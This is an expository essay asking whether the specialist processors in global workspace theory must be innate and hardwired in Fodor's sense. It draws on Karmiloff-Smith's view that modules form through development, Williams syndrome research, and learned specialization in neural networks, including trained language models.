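# Must the specialists of a global workspace be innate? Learned specialization and Fodor's fixed-architecture criterion

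## Global workspaces, specialists and Fodor's modules

Global workspace theory tries to explain why some of the information in a brain is conscious while most of it is not. The psychologist Bernard Baars set it out in *A cognitive theory of consciousness* (1988). He proposed that the nervous system contains a great many processors that each do one kind of work, mostly unconsciously and in parallel. They exchange information through a single shared workspace with a small capacity, called the global workspace, and a person is conscious of whatever occupies it at a given moment. According to *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, the theory began with the question of how a parallel nervous system with enormous capacity can produce such a narrow, serial stream of consciousness.

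A guest at a crowded party is following one conversation and could not repeat a word of the dozen others around her. Yet when someone across the room says her name, she hears it. Something in her must already have been processing that voice, well enough to pick out a name, without her knowing. Baars discussed similar laboratory experiments, in which people listen to two conversations at once. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) report in *A Case for AI Consciousness* that, on his reading, material from the unattended conversation becomes conscious if it is important, emotional or relevant enough, and even material that stays unconscious can influence how the listener understands an ambiguous word such as "bank" in the conversation she is following.

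In global workspace theory, specialists do the unconscious work. A specialist is a processor that does one kind of work in parallel with others and can exchange information with the workspace. Baars's examples include face recognition, the control of eye movements and the analysis of syntax. Much of what specialists do never needs the workspace. Baars compared the arrangement to a human community with a television station, where people handle routine dealings without the station and only novel business, which needs many specialists to cooperate, has to be broadcast.

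The workspace has limited capacity, so the specialists' outputs compete for it. A strong signal has an advantage, and several specialists can boost one signal together. But Baars thought even a strong signal keeps its place only if the specialists that receive it send back positive feedback, which is how he explained why a repeated, uninformative stimulus fades from awareness. Attention also favours some contents over others. The limit on capacity is clear in binocular rivalry, where an experimenter shows each eye a different picture and the viewer sees first one and then the other, but not both at once. The winning content goes out to many specialists simultaneously, which the theory's proponents call broadcast. Broadcast would explain why the guest, having heard her name, can respond in so many different ways, such as turning her head, trying to place the voice or answering.

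Ten years later, the neuroscientists Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) proposed a neural version of the scheme in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*. They divided the brain into two "computational spaces". One consists of specialized processors of five main kinds: perceptual, motor, long-term memory, evaluative and attentional. Each processor has dense local connections that "encapsulate" the information it works on. The other, the workspace, is a population of long-axon neurons spread unevenly across many areas of the cortex. These neurons send signals down to the specialists, amplifying some inputs and suppressing others. They are also so heavily interconnected that only one pattern can be active across the workspace at a time, whereas several representations can coexist inside the specialists.

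The modellers tested the idea in a simulation of the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word in ink of another colour and has to name the ink. They wired four word units and four colour units directly to four naming units, and made the word connections stronger because people read words more often than they name colours. The network could then read the word aloud without any workspace activity. When the reward switched to naming the ink, the network at first kept reading the word and made a run of errors. The errors raised a "vigilance" signal, workspace units became active in changing patterns, and after a search of about 30 trials the network settled on a pattern that amplified the colour pathway and damped the word pathway. In this model, top-down signals multiply a unit's ordinary input by a factor between 0 and 2, where 1 leaves the input unchanged. The modellers built the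 specialists into the network from the start, but the extra strength of the word pathway represents the effect of practice, and people have to learn to read colour words.

A mental state is access conscious to the extent that it is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action, and phenomenally conscious if there is something it feels like to be in it. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), some researchers think workspace theory explains only access consciousness, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take it to explain both kinds. The question of what specialists must be like arises on either reading.

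### What a system needs in order to have a workspace

To apply the theory to anything other than a human brain, someone has to decide which parts of it are essential. Butlin, Long and colleagues did this in 2023 with a list of four conditions, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reproduce and call the most influential recent treatment. In slightly shortened form:

1. There are several specialized systems that can operate in parallel.
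2. There is a workspace of limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck in the flow of information and requires a mechanism of selective attention.
3. There is global broadcast: information in the workspace is available to all the specialized systems.
4. Attention depends on the current state of the system, so that the workspace can query the specialized systems one after another in the course of a complex task.

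Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini found parts of this too strict. Their own four conditions, which they consider jointly necessary and sufficient for phenomenal consciousness if workspace theory is true, are these:

1. The system contains a set of parallel processing modules.
2. The modules generate representations that compete to pass through an information bottleneck into the workspace. Activity in the modules influences the outcome (bottom-up attention), and so does the state of the workspace (top-down attention).
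3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, including in ways that make them more coherent with one another and over time.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to sufficiently many of the modules.

The differences come largely from thought experiments. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge that if a person's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, she would still be conscious, and of vastly more, so they drop the requirement that the workspace be small. It also seems odd that a conscious system would lose consciousness if an engineer added one module that could send information to the workspace but receive none back, so broadcast need not reach every module. But when they imagine removing all the specialist parallel processors and leaving only the workspace, they report no strong intuition that what remains would be conscious. Such intuitions are weak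 evidence, but they suggest that the specialists are harder to give up than a fixed limit on capacity.

Both lists start with specialized processors that work in parallel, and neither requires those processors to have a particular origin. As worded, the first condition applies equally well to specialists that evolved and those acquired through practice.

### Fodor's modules

Workspace theorists often call specialists "modules", a term to which the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a stricter meaning. The two uses are related. Baars cited Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) when he defined a processor, and Dehaene (2026) still cited the same book when he introduced Baars's specialized processors in lecture slides for the Collège de France.

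Fodor described modules by nine features. They appear here in his order, with glosses that follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009):

1. Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow range of subject matter, such as faces or the structure of sentences.
2. Mandatory operation: it runs whenever the right stimulus arrives. A native speaker cannot hear English as mere noise.
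3. Limited central accessibility: its intermediate steps are closed to introspection, and only the end product reaches awareness.
4. Fast processing, which for Fodor meant roughly half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: while it works, it cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind.
6. Shallow outputs: its results are cheap to compute and fairly general, at the level of "dog" or "chair" but not "proton".
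7. Fixed neural architecture: it runs on circumscribed neural circuits that serve that system alone. *This feature is at issue here.*
8. Characteristic breakdown patterns: damage can remove one ability and spare the rest, as when a patient can no longer recognize faces but is otherwise normal.
9. Characteristic pace and sequence of development: it comes into operation on a schedule set largely from within, as first words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24 are supposed to do. *This feature is at issue too, because it is where innateness enters the list.*

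Features 7 and 9 together form what may be called the fixed-architecture criterion, which requires a module to be innately specified and realized in dedicated, hardwired neural structure. Fodor himself closely linked the two. In the first part of the book he summed up modular systems as "domain specific, innately specified, hardwired, autonomous, and not assembled". Two years later, in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985), he described perceptual processes as "largely innately specified" and characteristically tied to specific neural mechanisms.

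Fodor counted a system as modular if it was so "to some interesting extent", and did not treat the list as a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean having most of the nine features to an appreciable degree. Some features matter more than others, and encapsulation is close to essential. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with differently pointing arrowheads look unequal. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so the visual system is evidently not using what the viewer knows. In the sense that matters for workspace theory, a Fodorian module is a processor with most of these features, including encapsulation, innateness and fixed architecture. This is somewhat stricter than Fodor's own "most", which on its face would let a system lack two of the nine features and still count as a module.

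A specialist can be encapsulated without being innate, as one of Baars's own examples suggests. In experiments he describes, people hear a fragment such as "They all rose", where the context makes "rose" a verb. They then see either "stood" or "flower" and decide as fast as they can whether it is an English word. If the context had already settled the meaning of "rose", it should speed up the decision for "stood" but not for "flower". For the first few hundred milliseconds, the context makes no difference. The process that looks up word meanings therefore seems to be encapsulated in a modest sense, since it runs briefly without help from the rest of the sentence. Yet Baars supposed that this specialist "has presumably developed over many years of practice", and he suggested more generally that specialists can be thought of as highly practised, automatic skills. Although his book cites Fodor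 for the notion of a processor, some of the specialists it describes owe a good deal to learning.

Fodor's modules and the workspace's specialists also differ in scope. Fodor limited his claim to the systems that serve perception and language, and denied that belief formation and practical reasoning are modular. The model of Dehaene and colleagues has five kinds of processor, including circuits for long-term memory and evaluation, which fall outside Fodor's claim.

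### Specialization that training produces

The question is sharpest for artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made of many simple units. A typical unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to get its output. The weights largely determine what the network does, and before training they are usually random. During training, a program feeds the network examples, expresses how wrong its outputs are as a single number, the error, and calculates for each weight how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error, and the process repeats. For one weight *w* the rule is: new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope), where the slope is the rate at which the error rises as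 *w* rises. With a slope of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, the weight goes down by 0.02. The rule doesn't assign a job to any unit, so if a group of units ends up doing mostly one kind of work in a network whose designers built in no such division, the specialization is a product of training.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on research into Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They observe that the initial architecture has no separation between encapsulated modules and a global workspace, and that this separation appears with training because it is useful for flexible planning.

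Whether they can justifiably describe it that way depends on what counts as a specialist. If specialists must be Fodorian modules, and the fixed-architecture criterion is a strict requirement, then the parts of a trained network do not qualify, whatever they do and however well they do it. The first condition on both lists fails, and a system that learned its specialization may have no workspace, since it has nothing of the right kind for a workspace to connect. The same reasoning would disqualify the processor that recognizes printed words in humans, if that processor is a product of schooling. Other writers on the theory have been less strict. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* describes its specialists as exchanging information through "hard-wired or acquired pathways". If acquired pathways are good enough, a specialist's history matters much less than what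 it does now and how separately it does it.

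## What it means for a module to be innate and to have a fixed architecture

Before he listed any features of modules, Fodor set out five questions that a psychologist can ask about a cognitive system. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. Does it deal with one kind of subject matter, or does it work across many?
2. Is its structure innate, or does some kind of learning form it?
3. Do its basic operations correspond fairly directly to operations of the nervous system, or does it consist of many simpler subprocesses put together?
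4. Is it hardwired, which here means that it runs on specific, localized and elaborately structured neural systems, or does it run on tissue that could have done other jobs about as well?
5. Does it work with its own resources, or does it share memory, attention and so on with other systems?

A typical module gets the first answer each time, though Fodor expected the answers to be a matter of "more or less".

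Origin and hardware are separate questions on this list, so a system could be hardwired without being innate. Fodor thought this unlikely, and he began his argument by comparing two adding machines. One adds two numbers in a single step, perhaps by measuring voltages in a circuit. The other runs through a series of smaller calculations. Both can run the same programs and give the same answers, so a user could not tell them apart, but an engineer who opened the cases could. Many psychologists hoped the mind was like the second machine, because if its faculties are made of simple parts, learning may have assembled them.

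Fodor doubted that learning could build a module. Empiricists had relied on association, which copies regularities of the world into the mind. If thunder keeps following lightning, for example, the thought of one comes to bring up the thought of the other. It's hard to see how such copying could build a device that works out the grammar of sentences. Nativists add the poverty of the stimulus argument, that experience doesn't seem to contain enough information to specify such a device. Fodor also argued that if learning builds the faculties, the brain should start out diffuse, with most regions able to take on most jobs. Experience might then alter connections here and there, but he wrote that "it would be astonishing" if experience produced specialized neural structures on a large scale. A nativist instead expects a brain divided into large, distinct structures.

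Fodor called his link between innateness and hardwiring "all pretty loose", and he allowed that learning could "in logical principle" result in elaborate and specific neural structure. The link therefore depends on a guess about what learning can do to a brain, and evidence about brains could disprove that guess.

### Why dedicated wiring goes with encapsulation

The link between dedicated wiring and encapsulation is tighter. If a nerve tract runs from A to B, B can easily use whatever A computes, but B has to do without C if no tract runs from C to B. The connections therefore determine which parts can consult which. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, on this account, no connection carries the viewer's knowledge that the lines are equal to the circuits that determine how long they look. In 1985 Fodor described a module's access to information as "relatively rigidly and relatively permanently constrained"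 by general features of the mind's architecture. A juror who sets aside a rumour is not constrained in this way, because she could start using it at any moment.

*Allocating structure to function* (2014) describes dedicated neural structure, domain specificity and encapsulation as mutually supporting in Fodor's scheme. If two processors used the same neurons, the activity of one could easily affect the other, which would weaken their encapsulation. Thinking draws on information from everywhere, so Fodor associated it with "diffuse neurological structures".

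Information can also be kept out of a mechanism that has the connections to receive it. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), note that a mechanism might have access to a great deal of information but process only what arrives in the right format. One of their examples is a system that makes inferences about how often events occur and responds only to information in the form of frequencies. The argument from wiring also doesn't depend on when the connections formed. A connection that took its final form at the age of seven, while a child was learning to read, would favour some inputs over others just as effectively as one present at birth.

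### Four claims in one criterion

The fixed-architecture criterion combines four claims that are worth stating separately:

1. *Innate origin.* The processor's characteristic structure comes from biological development and not from learning about the things it will later process. Experience may still be necessary to set development going.
2. *Dedicated hardware.* The circuits that do this processor's work do no other work.
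3. *Definite location.* Those circuits lie in a place, or a set of places, that an anatomist could describe in advance and find again in another normal brain.
4. *Stability over time.* Once the processor is working, later experience does not give it a different job or move the job to different circuits.

Innate origin is the hardest to define. Farina's *Three Approaches to Human Cognitive Development* mentions a survey by Mameli and Bateson that distinguished 26 definitions of innateness in the scientific literature. Two of the proposals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* are that a trait is innate if the genes specify it and that it is innate if it develops the same way across different environments. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a nativist, uses a simpler definition in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, counting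 machinery as built in if it arises through developmental biology "independently of specific experience".

Much depends on the word "specific". The early visual system needs visual experience during a sensitive period early in life to develop properly, but few people would conclude that an animal learns to see as a student learns chess. In *Modularity, Development and ‘Theory of Mind’*, Scholl and Leslie (1999) suggest a useful test: does the environment change *what* develops, or only *when*? They apply it to theory of mind, the ability to explain what people do by their beliefs and desires. In tests of this ability, a child has to work out what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. Children with several siblings pass a few months earlier than only children, but they don't end up with a different concept of belief. Scholl and Leslie therefore infer that siblings trigger the ability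 rather than teach it.

Fodor distinguished innate information from innate mechanisms. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that children are born with information about what human languages can be like. An example of a mechanism is whatever lets people repeat only about seven unrelated items after hearing a list once. That limit, if there is one, comes from the mechanism, not from believing a rule to stop at seven. When Fodor calls a module innate, he mainly means that its mechanism is innate, although it may well contain innate information too.

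Fodor's ninth feature, a characteristic pace and sequence of development, is best taken as a sign of innate origin rather than as innateness itself. He agreed with Chomsky that mental faculties develop much as the body does, and no one learns to grow arms or reach puberty. But a regular timetable can have other causes. For example, most children in a given country learn to read at about the same age because that is when schools teach them.

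Almost any combination of the four claims can be true without the others. A newborn's reflex of closing its fingers around whatever touches its palm is innate, yet it normally disappears within about half a year. An adult's command of English grammar is very stable, but nobody is born with it. The part of the motor cortex that controls the hand is in much the same place in everyone, but it is used for typing, knitting and playing the piano and is not dedicated to any of them. Fodor thought memory was a plausible candidate for an innate faculty, yet it serves many kinds of subject matter.

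The immune system has something close to dedicated hardware without a definite location. After a case of measles, the body keeps cells that recognize the measles virus and little else. These cells are acquired and can last for decades, but they circulate instead of working in one fixed place. The idea of a mental processor organized like this is coherent, whether or not any exists. Fodor left room for it in 1985, when he said only that the neural mechanisms of perception are "sometimes" tied to specific places.

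The table applies the four claims to some familiar abilities. The entries are rough, and the ones for reading and faces depend on brain evidence that is still disputed.

| | Innate origin | Dedicated hardware | Definite location | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | No: people learn it, usually at school | Disputed | Largely, in fluent readers | High once the reader is fluent |
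| Face recognition | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, but in several regions | Higher in adults than in infants |
| Touch-typing | No | Unlikely: other manual skills use much of the same circuitry | Only roughly | Durable, but open to retraining |
| Blink reflex | Yes | Mostly, though deliberate blinks use the same muscles | Yes, in the brainstem | High, though training can add new triggers |

Only the reflex comes close to meeting all four. Reflexes appear very early. According to *Sensory and Motor development*, a fetus of eight weeks will bend its neck away from a hair that touches its cheek, and the reflexes needed for life are usually present by 26 weeks of gestation. The blink reflex is also encapsulated. In Fodor's example, you blink when a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, even if you are certain that he would never hurt you.

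Yet Fodor introduced reflexes to contrast them with perception. A reflex goes more or less straight from stimulus to response, whereas a perceptual module has to infer things such as an object's shape from the pattern of light on the retina. So reflexes, which fit the fixed-architecture criterion best, lack the fairly complex computation that he considered central to modules. Touch-typing fits the criterion poorly but has several other features on his list. It is fast, and many fluent typists find it hard to say where the letters are on the keyboard, although they type them without trouble. An innate and fixed architecture is evidently a poor guide to whether a processor has the other features.

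### The dispute over the essential feature

If a system can have some of these features without the others, a theorist has to decide which are essential to a module. By 1985, Fodor had called encapsulation "an essential property of modular systems" and said that they "tend to" have the other features. According to Farina, he later narrowed the essentials to encapsulation and domain specificity. In neither case did he count innateness or fixed neural architecture as essential.

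Scholl and Leslie go further in the same direction. They think the essence of a module is a restriction on the flow of information into or out of it. They list fixed and specialized neural structures among the "symptoms" of modularity, which modules often have but need not. In a footnote they add that the modularity view "obviously" does not require innateness. This concession is significant because they argue at length that theory of mind, the case they care about, has a specific innate basis. They don't think that calling something a module should settle whether it is innate.

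They also see no reason why a mature module should stop changing. A person's mental dictionary starts empty and fills with words from the environment, yet it could still belong to a language module if only a few other mechanisms have access to it. They think a module could, in principle, even use its own restricted input to change which information it lets in and out. The module would then not be stable over time, but it would remain encapsulated from the person's general beliefs throughout.

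The psychologist Max Coltheart thought that Fodor should have defined a module simply as "a cognitive system whose application is domain ...", according to *What Are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?* (Butterfill, 2007). On this definition, a system that handles only printed words would be a module whether or not it was learned. Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who developed a theory on which modules can form gradually during childhood, called innateness "orthogonal" to modularity, meaning that a module may or may not be innate.

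Barrett and Kurzban take functional specialization to be the core of modularity. They compare the mind to the body, where the liver, the eye and a hair follicle are each specialized for what they do, though no single checklist of features would cover them all. Similarly, some mental mechanisms may be encapsulated and others not, depending on their functions. On this view, an experiment showing that a system lacks one of Fodor's features would not rule it out as a module.

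This view is strict about a module's history, though it sounds like the most liberal of all. Barrett and Kurzban intend "an explicitly evolutionary reading" of function and specialization, so a module's function is whatever natural selection shaped it to do. A circuit that became specialized for reading would not have reading as its function in this sense, since writing is only about five thousand years old. They do allow a mechanism to process, as a by-product, information that it did not evolve to process. They also take selection to act on the developmental systems that build modules, so experience can help build them. But a specialist with no evolved function would probably not count as specialized on their definition, whereas in the broader sense of functional specialization only its present contribution matters.

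Butterfill thinks the disagreement over what counts as a module is about more than the choice of a definition. His example is the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's "core knowledge systems", which are domain-specific and encapsulated like Fodor's modules but may differ from them in other ways. Various researchers have presented core knowledge as a rival to Fodor's modules, as something that exists alongside them, and as a restatement of the same idea. If a module is just whatever has the features on someone's list, we can decide which of these views is right only by stipulation.

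Butterfill also argues that a list cannot explain what people want modules to explain. The psychologist Ken Cheng found that disoriented rats used the geometry of their surroundings to work out where they were. They ignored other features, even when the geometry fitted two places equally well and those features would have distinguished them, though they used such features for other purposes. Cheng proposed that a module for spatial location takes in only geometric information. Butterfill objects that if "module" just means "encapsulated process", this does little more than name the rats' limitation. Later researchers have challenged Cheng's findings, but the point about explanation doesn't depend on them. Butterfill suggests that modular processes differ from others in being computations of a special kind, and that this should explain why they tend to be encapsulated and domain-specific.

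The objection applies especially strongly to fixed architecture. Butterfill gives several reasons to doubt that each module has its own piece of brain, so that damage to one piece removes one ability and leaves the others alone. Detecting faces appears to involve at least three regions of the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, with different but related specializations. Damage in infancy can greatly change what the parts of the brain do while causing only subtle deficits in thinking. Developmental disorders of face recognition also look quite different from the effects of injuries to adult brains.

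Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, whose work Butterfill cites, found something similar in artificial networks that learned to form the past tense of verbs. Damaging a network before training had strikingly different effects from damaging it afterward, including on what its components came to specialize in. If fixed architecture were part of the definition of a module, a theorist would have to say that the systems in such cases are not modules, or that the findings must be misleading. It seems better to leave fixed architecture out of the definition and find out which modules have it. However, *Beyond modular and non-modular states* (2025) reports that researchers still do not agree on what a module is and apply the term to both innate systems and learned tasks.

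### How a mind is organized and how it got that way

Part of the confusion comes from conflating two questions that the philosopher Gabriel Segal separated in *The modularity of theory of mind* (1996). Synchronic modules belong to an account of how a mind is organized at a given moment, which asks whether some definite part of a person enables her to do some definite thing. Diachronic modules belong to an account of how that ability developed. Scholl and Leslie turn Segal's distinction into one between two kinds of mechanism. In their version, a diachronic module is a device that takes in experience and produces a synchronic module.

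Grammar is the main example. Some languages, such as Italian, let a speaker leave out the subject of a sentence, and others, such as English, generally don't. On Chomsky's account, a child is born with a device that has something like a switch for this, called a parameter, which is set by the speech she hears. The device is the diachronic module, and it produces the synchronic module, which is the adult's knowledge of Italian or English grammar. The adult's grammar is therefore not innate, although the range of grammars the device can produce is.

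Segal thought that theory of mind might develop in this way too. Most children begin to pass tests about mistaken beliefs around the age of four, and he suggested that a parameter then switches from a cruder concept, which does not yet distinguish pretending from believing, to the adult concept of belief. Scholl and Leslie answer that a parameter is useful only where development can have more than one result, and theory of mind seems to turn out the same everywhere. They also cite an experiment with three-year-olds who had wrongly expected to find Smarties (a kind of sweet) in a box. Most of those who could report their earlier belief said that they had really believed it and had not just been pretending, so they seem to have had both concepts already. Scholl and Leslie also warn that if theorists may add as many parameters as they like, the hypothesis of a module becomes almost impossible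 to refute.

A synchronic module could therefore have at least three kinds of history. It could mature towards a single result once experience triggers it, an innate device could produce it by setting parameters, or a person could acquire it through learning and practice, with no innate device for that particular subject. An observer who looked only at the finished processor might not be able to tell which had happened. Innateness concerns a module's history, dedicated hardware and definite location concern its present organization, and stability concerns what happens to it afterwards. Both lists of workspace conditions describe a system as it runs, so the specialists on them are synchronic.

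Marcus is a nativist who rejects the common assumption that whatever is innate must also be fixed. As Farina explains, Marcus distinguishes hardwiring from prewiring. A hardwired ability is predetermined by the genes and develops along rigid lines. A prewired brain has structure before the relevant experience, but later experience can partly reprogram it. Marcus gives genes a leading role even in this reprogramming, because learning depends on cascades in which one gene sets off others and so changes the connections between neurons. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, he says he knows of no nativist, Fodor and Chomsky included, who denies the importance of learning.

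Farina replies that this is hard to recognize as nativism. If experience can rewire the initial structure, he argues, Marcus's view fits within neuroconstructivism, which holds that genes and environment shape the brain's specialized parts together and neither has priority. He also thinks Marcus underestimates the amount of rewiring, since there is a second period of intense change in adolescence and some change throughout life. The two may be partly disagreeing about what to call the position, but on either description a processor can have an innate starting point and still change what it does.

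## Karmiloff-Smith on modules as the result of development

Annette Karmiloff-Smith spent about 13 years at Geneva University, where Jean Piaget dominated the study of child development. Piaget thought that children build knowledge through general processes that work in much the same way on every subject, whereas Fodor thought that much of the mind's structure is innate and differs from one subject to another. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), Karmiloff-Smith tried to reconcile the two views. She argued that adults may well have modules, but only as a result of development. In her *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), she wrote that the mind does not begin with "prespecified modules" and that development involves gradual "modularization".

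Karmiloff-Smith reached this view slowly. Thomas and Johnson (2018), in *Thinking Developmentally from Constructivism to Neuroconstructivism*, note that in an earlier study of children's drawing she still called the basic syntax of language innately specified and modular. By 1992, she had rejected the idea that modules in general are innate. On her account, an adult's module might have its own circuits in a predictable place, but it acquires them during childhood.

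### How a small bias becomes a specialist

Karmiloff-Smith, a neuroconstructivist, thought that experience played a large part in shaping the brain, but she didn't think the newborn brain was a blank slate. In *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (1998), she used the example of inhibition, the suppression of unwanted responses. A single inhibitory mechanism for the whole mind would be domain-general, while separate mechanisms for language, theory of mind and movement, present from birth, would be domain-specific. She proposed something in between, which she called a domain-relevant mechanism, that works somewhat better on one kind of input but can process other kinds less efficiently.

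Development then turns domain-relevant mechanisms into domain-specific ones, roughly as follows:

1. *Small biases.* The infant's circuits differ slightly, for example in how easily their neurons fire. A circuit with a feedback loop suits speech, which arrives as a sequence, better than it suits a still picture.
2. *Selective attention.* Infants attend to some things more than others, so some circuits get much more practice with particular inputs.
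3. *Competition.* Areas of the cortex have many more connections with each other in infancy than in adulthood, so the same input can reach several circuits. Those that deal with it well strengthen their connections, while other connections disappear.
4. *Specialization.* The winning circuit comes to respond to a narrower range of inputs, and its work becomes more automatic. An injury to it can now remove one ability and spare the rest.

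Karmiloff-Smith illustrates the process with a small neural network that O'Reilly and McClelland described in 1992. Two groups of units received identical visual input and differed only in how quickly their activity changed. During training, the fast group came to represent where an object was and the slow group what it was. The adult brain has separate pathways for these jobs, and some neuropsychologists had taken this division to be innate because brain damage can impair either pathway alone. In the network, nobody assigned the jobs, and the split probably arose because a moving object's position keeps changing while its identity stays the same. But the modellers supplied the two separate channels, so the network doesn't show that experience can create them.

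In *An Alternative to Domain-general or Domain-specific Frameworks for Theorizing about Human Evolution* (2015), Karmiloff-Smith cites evidence that real brains specialize gradually too. In infants, faces and speech activate several areas in both hemispheres. Later the activity concentrates mainly in the right hemisphere for identifying faces and in the left for speech sounds and producing grammar. When a child suffers localized brain damage around birth, the site of the damage is related to any language problems only for a short time, and the relationship differs from the one found in brain-damaged adults.

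Before the technology existed to test it, Karmiloff-Smith predicted that brain circuits would specialize gradually. If Fodor was right, she wrote, particular circuits should respond to particular kinds of input from the very start. Thomas and Johnson, her colleagues, think the results have broadly proved her right. Yet gradual change could also come from maturation, as puberty does. To tell maturation from learning, researchers have to compare brains that have had different experiences, not only brains of different ages.

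Karmiloff-Smith also argued that genes cannot contain a complete wiring diagram of the brain, because humans have at most some 30,000 genes but around 100 billion neurons, each with up to 10,000 connections. This is true, but a nativist doesn't need a gene for every connection. Genes build a hand without specifying each cell, and they might build a module the same way.

### Williams syndrome and the idea of a broken module

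When a stroke leaves an adult unable to recognize faces but otherwise normal, it's natural to infer that the stroke damaged a specialist for faces. In the 1990s some researchers reasoned the same way about children with genetic disorders. They thought that if a child had one weak ability and one strong one, a faulty gene must have damaged one innate module and left another intact.

Their favourite example was Williams syndrome, a rare condition caused by a small deletion from one copy of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome typically have IQs between about 50 and 65 and are very poor at spatial tasks and arithmetic, but they often speak fluently and are good at recognizing faces. The psychologist Steven Pinker contrasted them with children who have specific language impairment, whose grammar is poor although their intelligence seems normal. He argued that the genes of people with Williams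 syndrome impair intelligence but spare grammar, and that the genes of children with specific language impairment do the reverse.

Karmiloff-Smith thought it was a mistake to compare people with Williams syndrome to stroke patients. A stroke patient's brain developed normally for decades before the injury. In Williams syndrome the brain develops differently from the start, so an ability that looks normal may not work in the normal way.

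Karmiloff-Smith's best evidence, which she described in the lecture *Elementary, my dear Watson, the clue is in the genes* (2001), concerned faces. In the Benton test, a person sees one face and has to find the three pictures of it among six faces shown at different angles. Children and adults with Williams syndrome tend to score in the normal range. Her group confirmed this and then gave them more detailed tests. The Williams group did as well as the controls on items that required attention to only one feature, such as the eyes or the shape of the ears, but performed at chance on items that depended on the arrangement of the whole face.

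Most people find upside-down faces much harder to recognize, because they can no longer take in the whole arrangement at once. People with Williams syndrome also differed here, doing equally well either way up, apparently because they examined single features in both cases. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed that the brains of controls responded differently to human faces, monkey faces and cars, while the brains of people with Williams syndrome processed all three in the same way. A normal score on the Benton test is therefore poor evidence of a normal face module.

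She also argued that fluent speech in someone with an IQ of 51 does not prove that language develops independently of intelligence. That person may have a mental age of seven, and most children have acquired most of their language by five. *Dethroning the myth* (Karmiloff-Smith, Brown and colleagues, 2003) criticized the persistent claim that either the grammar or the face processing of people with Williams syndrome is intact.

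### Do infants show the adult pattern?

If a genetic disorder damages some modules and spares others, the pattern of strengths and weaknesses should be visible early in life. Paterson, Brown and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive modularity and genetic disorders* (1999) by comparing Williams syndrome with Down syndrome. Paterson's *Language and number in Down syndrome* (2001) describes the experiments more fully. Adults with Williams syndrome generally have better vocabularies, while adults with Down syndrome did better on her number tests.

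The infants had an average age of about 30 months and an average mental age of about 16 months. Two control groups of typically developing children matched them, one in actual age and the other in mental age. To test vocabulary, an experimenter showed each child two pictures, such as a cup and a clock, for five seconds and told the child to look at one of them. A child who knows the word should look longer at the right picture. To test number, the experimenter repeatedly showed cards with two objects, then showed two cards with new objects, one with two and the other with three. A child who has noticed that there were always two objects should look longer at the card with three.

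| | Toddlers | Older children and adults |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15 with Williams syndrome and 22 with Down syndrome: both groups looked longer at the named picture, much as children of the same mental age did | 7 with each syndrome: the Williams group was less far behind its age |
| Number | 13 with Williams syndrome and 22 with Down syndrome: the Williams group looked longer at the three, and the Down group did not | 8 with Williams syndrome and 9 with Down syndrome: the Down group did better |

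In the number test, older participants judged which of two groups had more dots. People normally take longer when the numbers are close, such as 7 and 8, than when they are far apart, such as 7 and 2. Participants with Down syndrome were slow but clearly showed this pattern, while those with Williams syndrome did not show it reliably.

People with Williams syndrome thus seem to start with relatively good number skills and delayed vocabulary, and to show the opposite pattern as adults. The toddlers' results count against two inferences that someone who looked only at adults would have made: that a number module was broken from birth, and that a language module was always intact.

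These results don't quite refute innate modules. The groups were small, and the toddlers and adults were different people. Noticing a change from two to three may also require a different ability from comparing larger groups of dots, so a nativist could suppose that one innate number system is intact and another is damaged. Paterson herself considered it possible that some other foundation of number skills fails in Williams syndrome. The evidence on vocabulary is weaker still. She describes the two groups of toddlers as equally delayed, but the Down group showed a somewhat weaker preference for the named picture, so a small difference between the syndromes may already have existed.

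### From genes to specific deficits

The genetic evidence makes a simple link between genes and modules look doubtful. Geneticists studied a family in which some members had spatial difficulties and had lost one copy of each of two Williams syndrome genes. They attributed the difficulties to one of these genes, LIMK1, and the press announced a gene for spatial cognition. Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues then examined four people who had lost a copy of LIMK1 but did not have the syndrome. None of them showed the syndrome's characteristic gap between language and spatial skills. One was studying engineering at university. Another, an eight-year-old girl, had well above normal intelligence even though she had lost one copy of 13 of the 17 genes then known in the Williams syndrome region.

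Even when a single gene causes a specific problem, it may do so indirectly. Karmiloff-Smith gives the example of a Costa Rican family in which about half the members, over eight generations, began to go deaf around the age of ten. Geneticists traced the deafness to one mutation, and a press report announced a gene for hearing. But the gene's protein helps organize fibres that keep cells rigid in much of the body. The mutation affects hearing because the hair cells of the ear are more sensitive than other cells to a slight loss of rigidity.

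She suggested that specific language impairment might have a similar explanation. If an infant is slightly late in learning to process rapid changes in sound, some parts of grammar may suffer much more than others. In support, she cited a finding that training with sounds alone also improved grammar. Some adolescents and adults with the impairment have no detectable problem with rapid sounds, but she replied that they may have had one earlier that disappeared after it had affected their grammar. Because this would be hard to check in adults, she wanted researchers to follow at-risk children from before they begin to speak.

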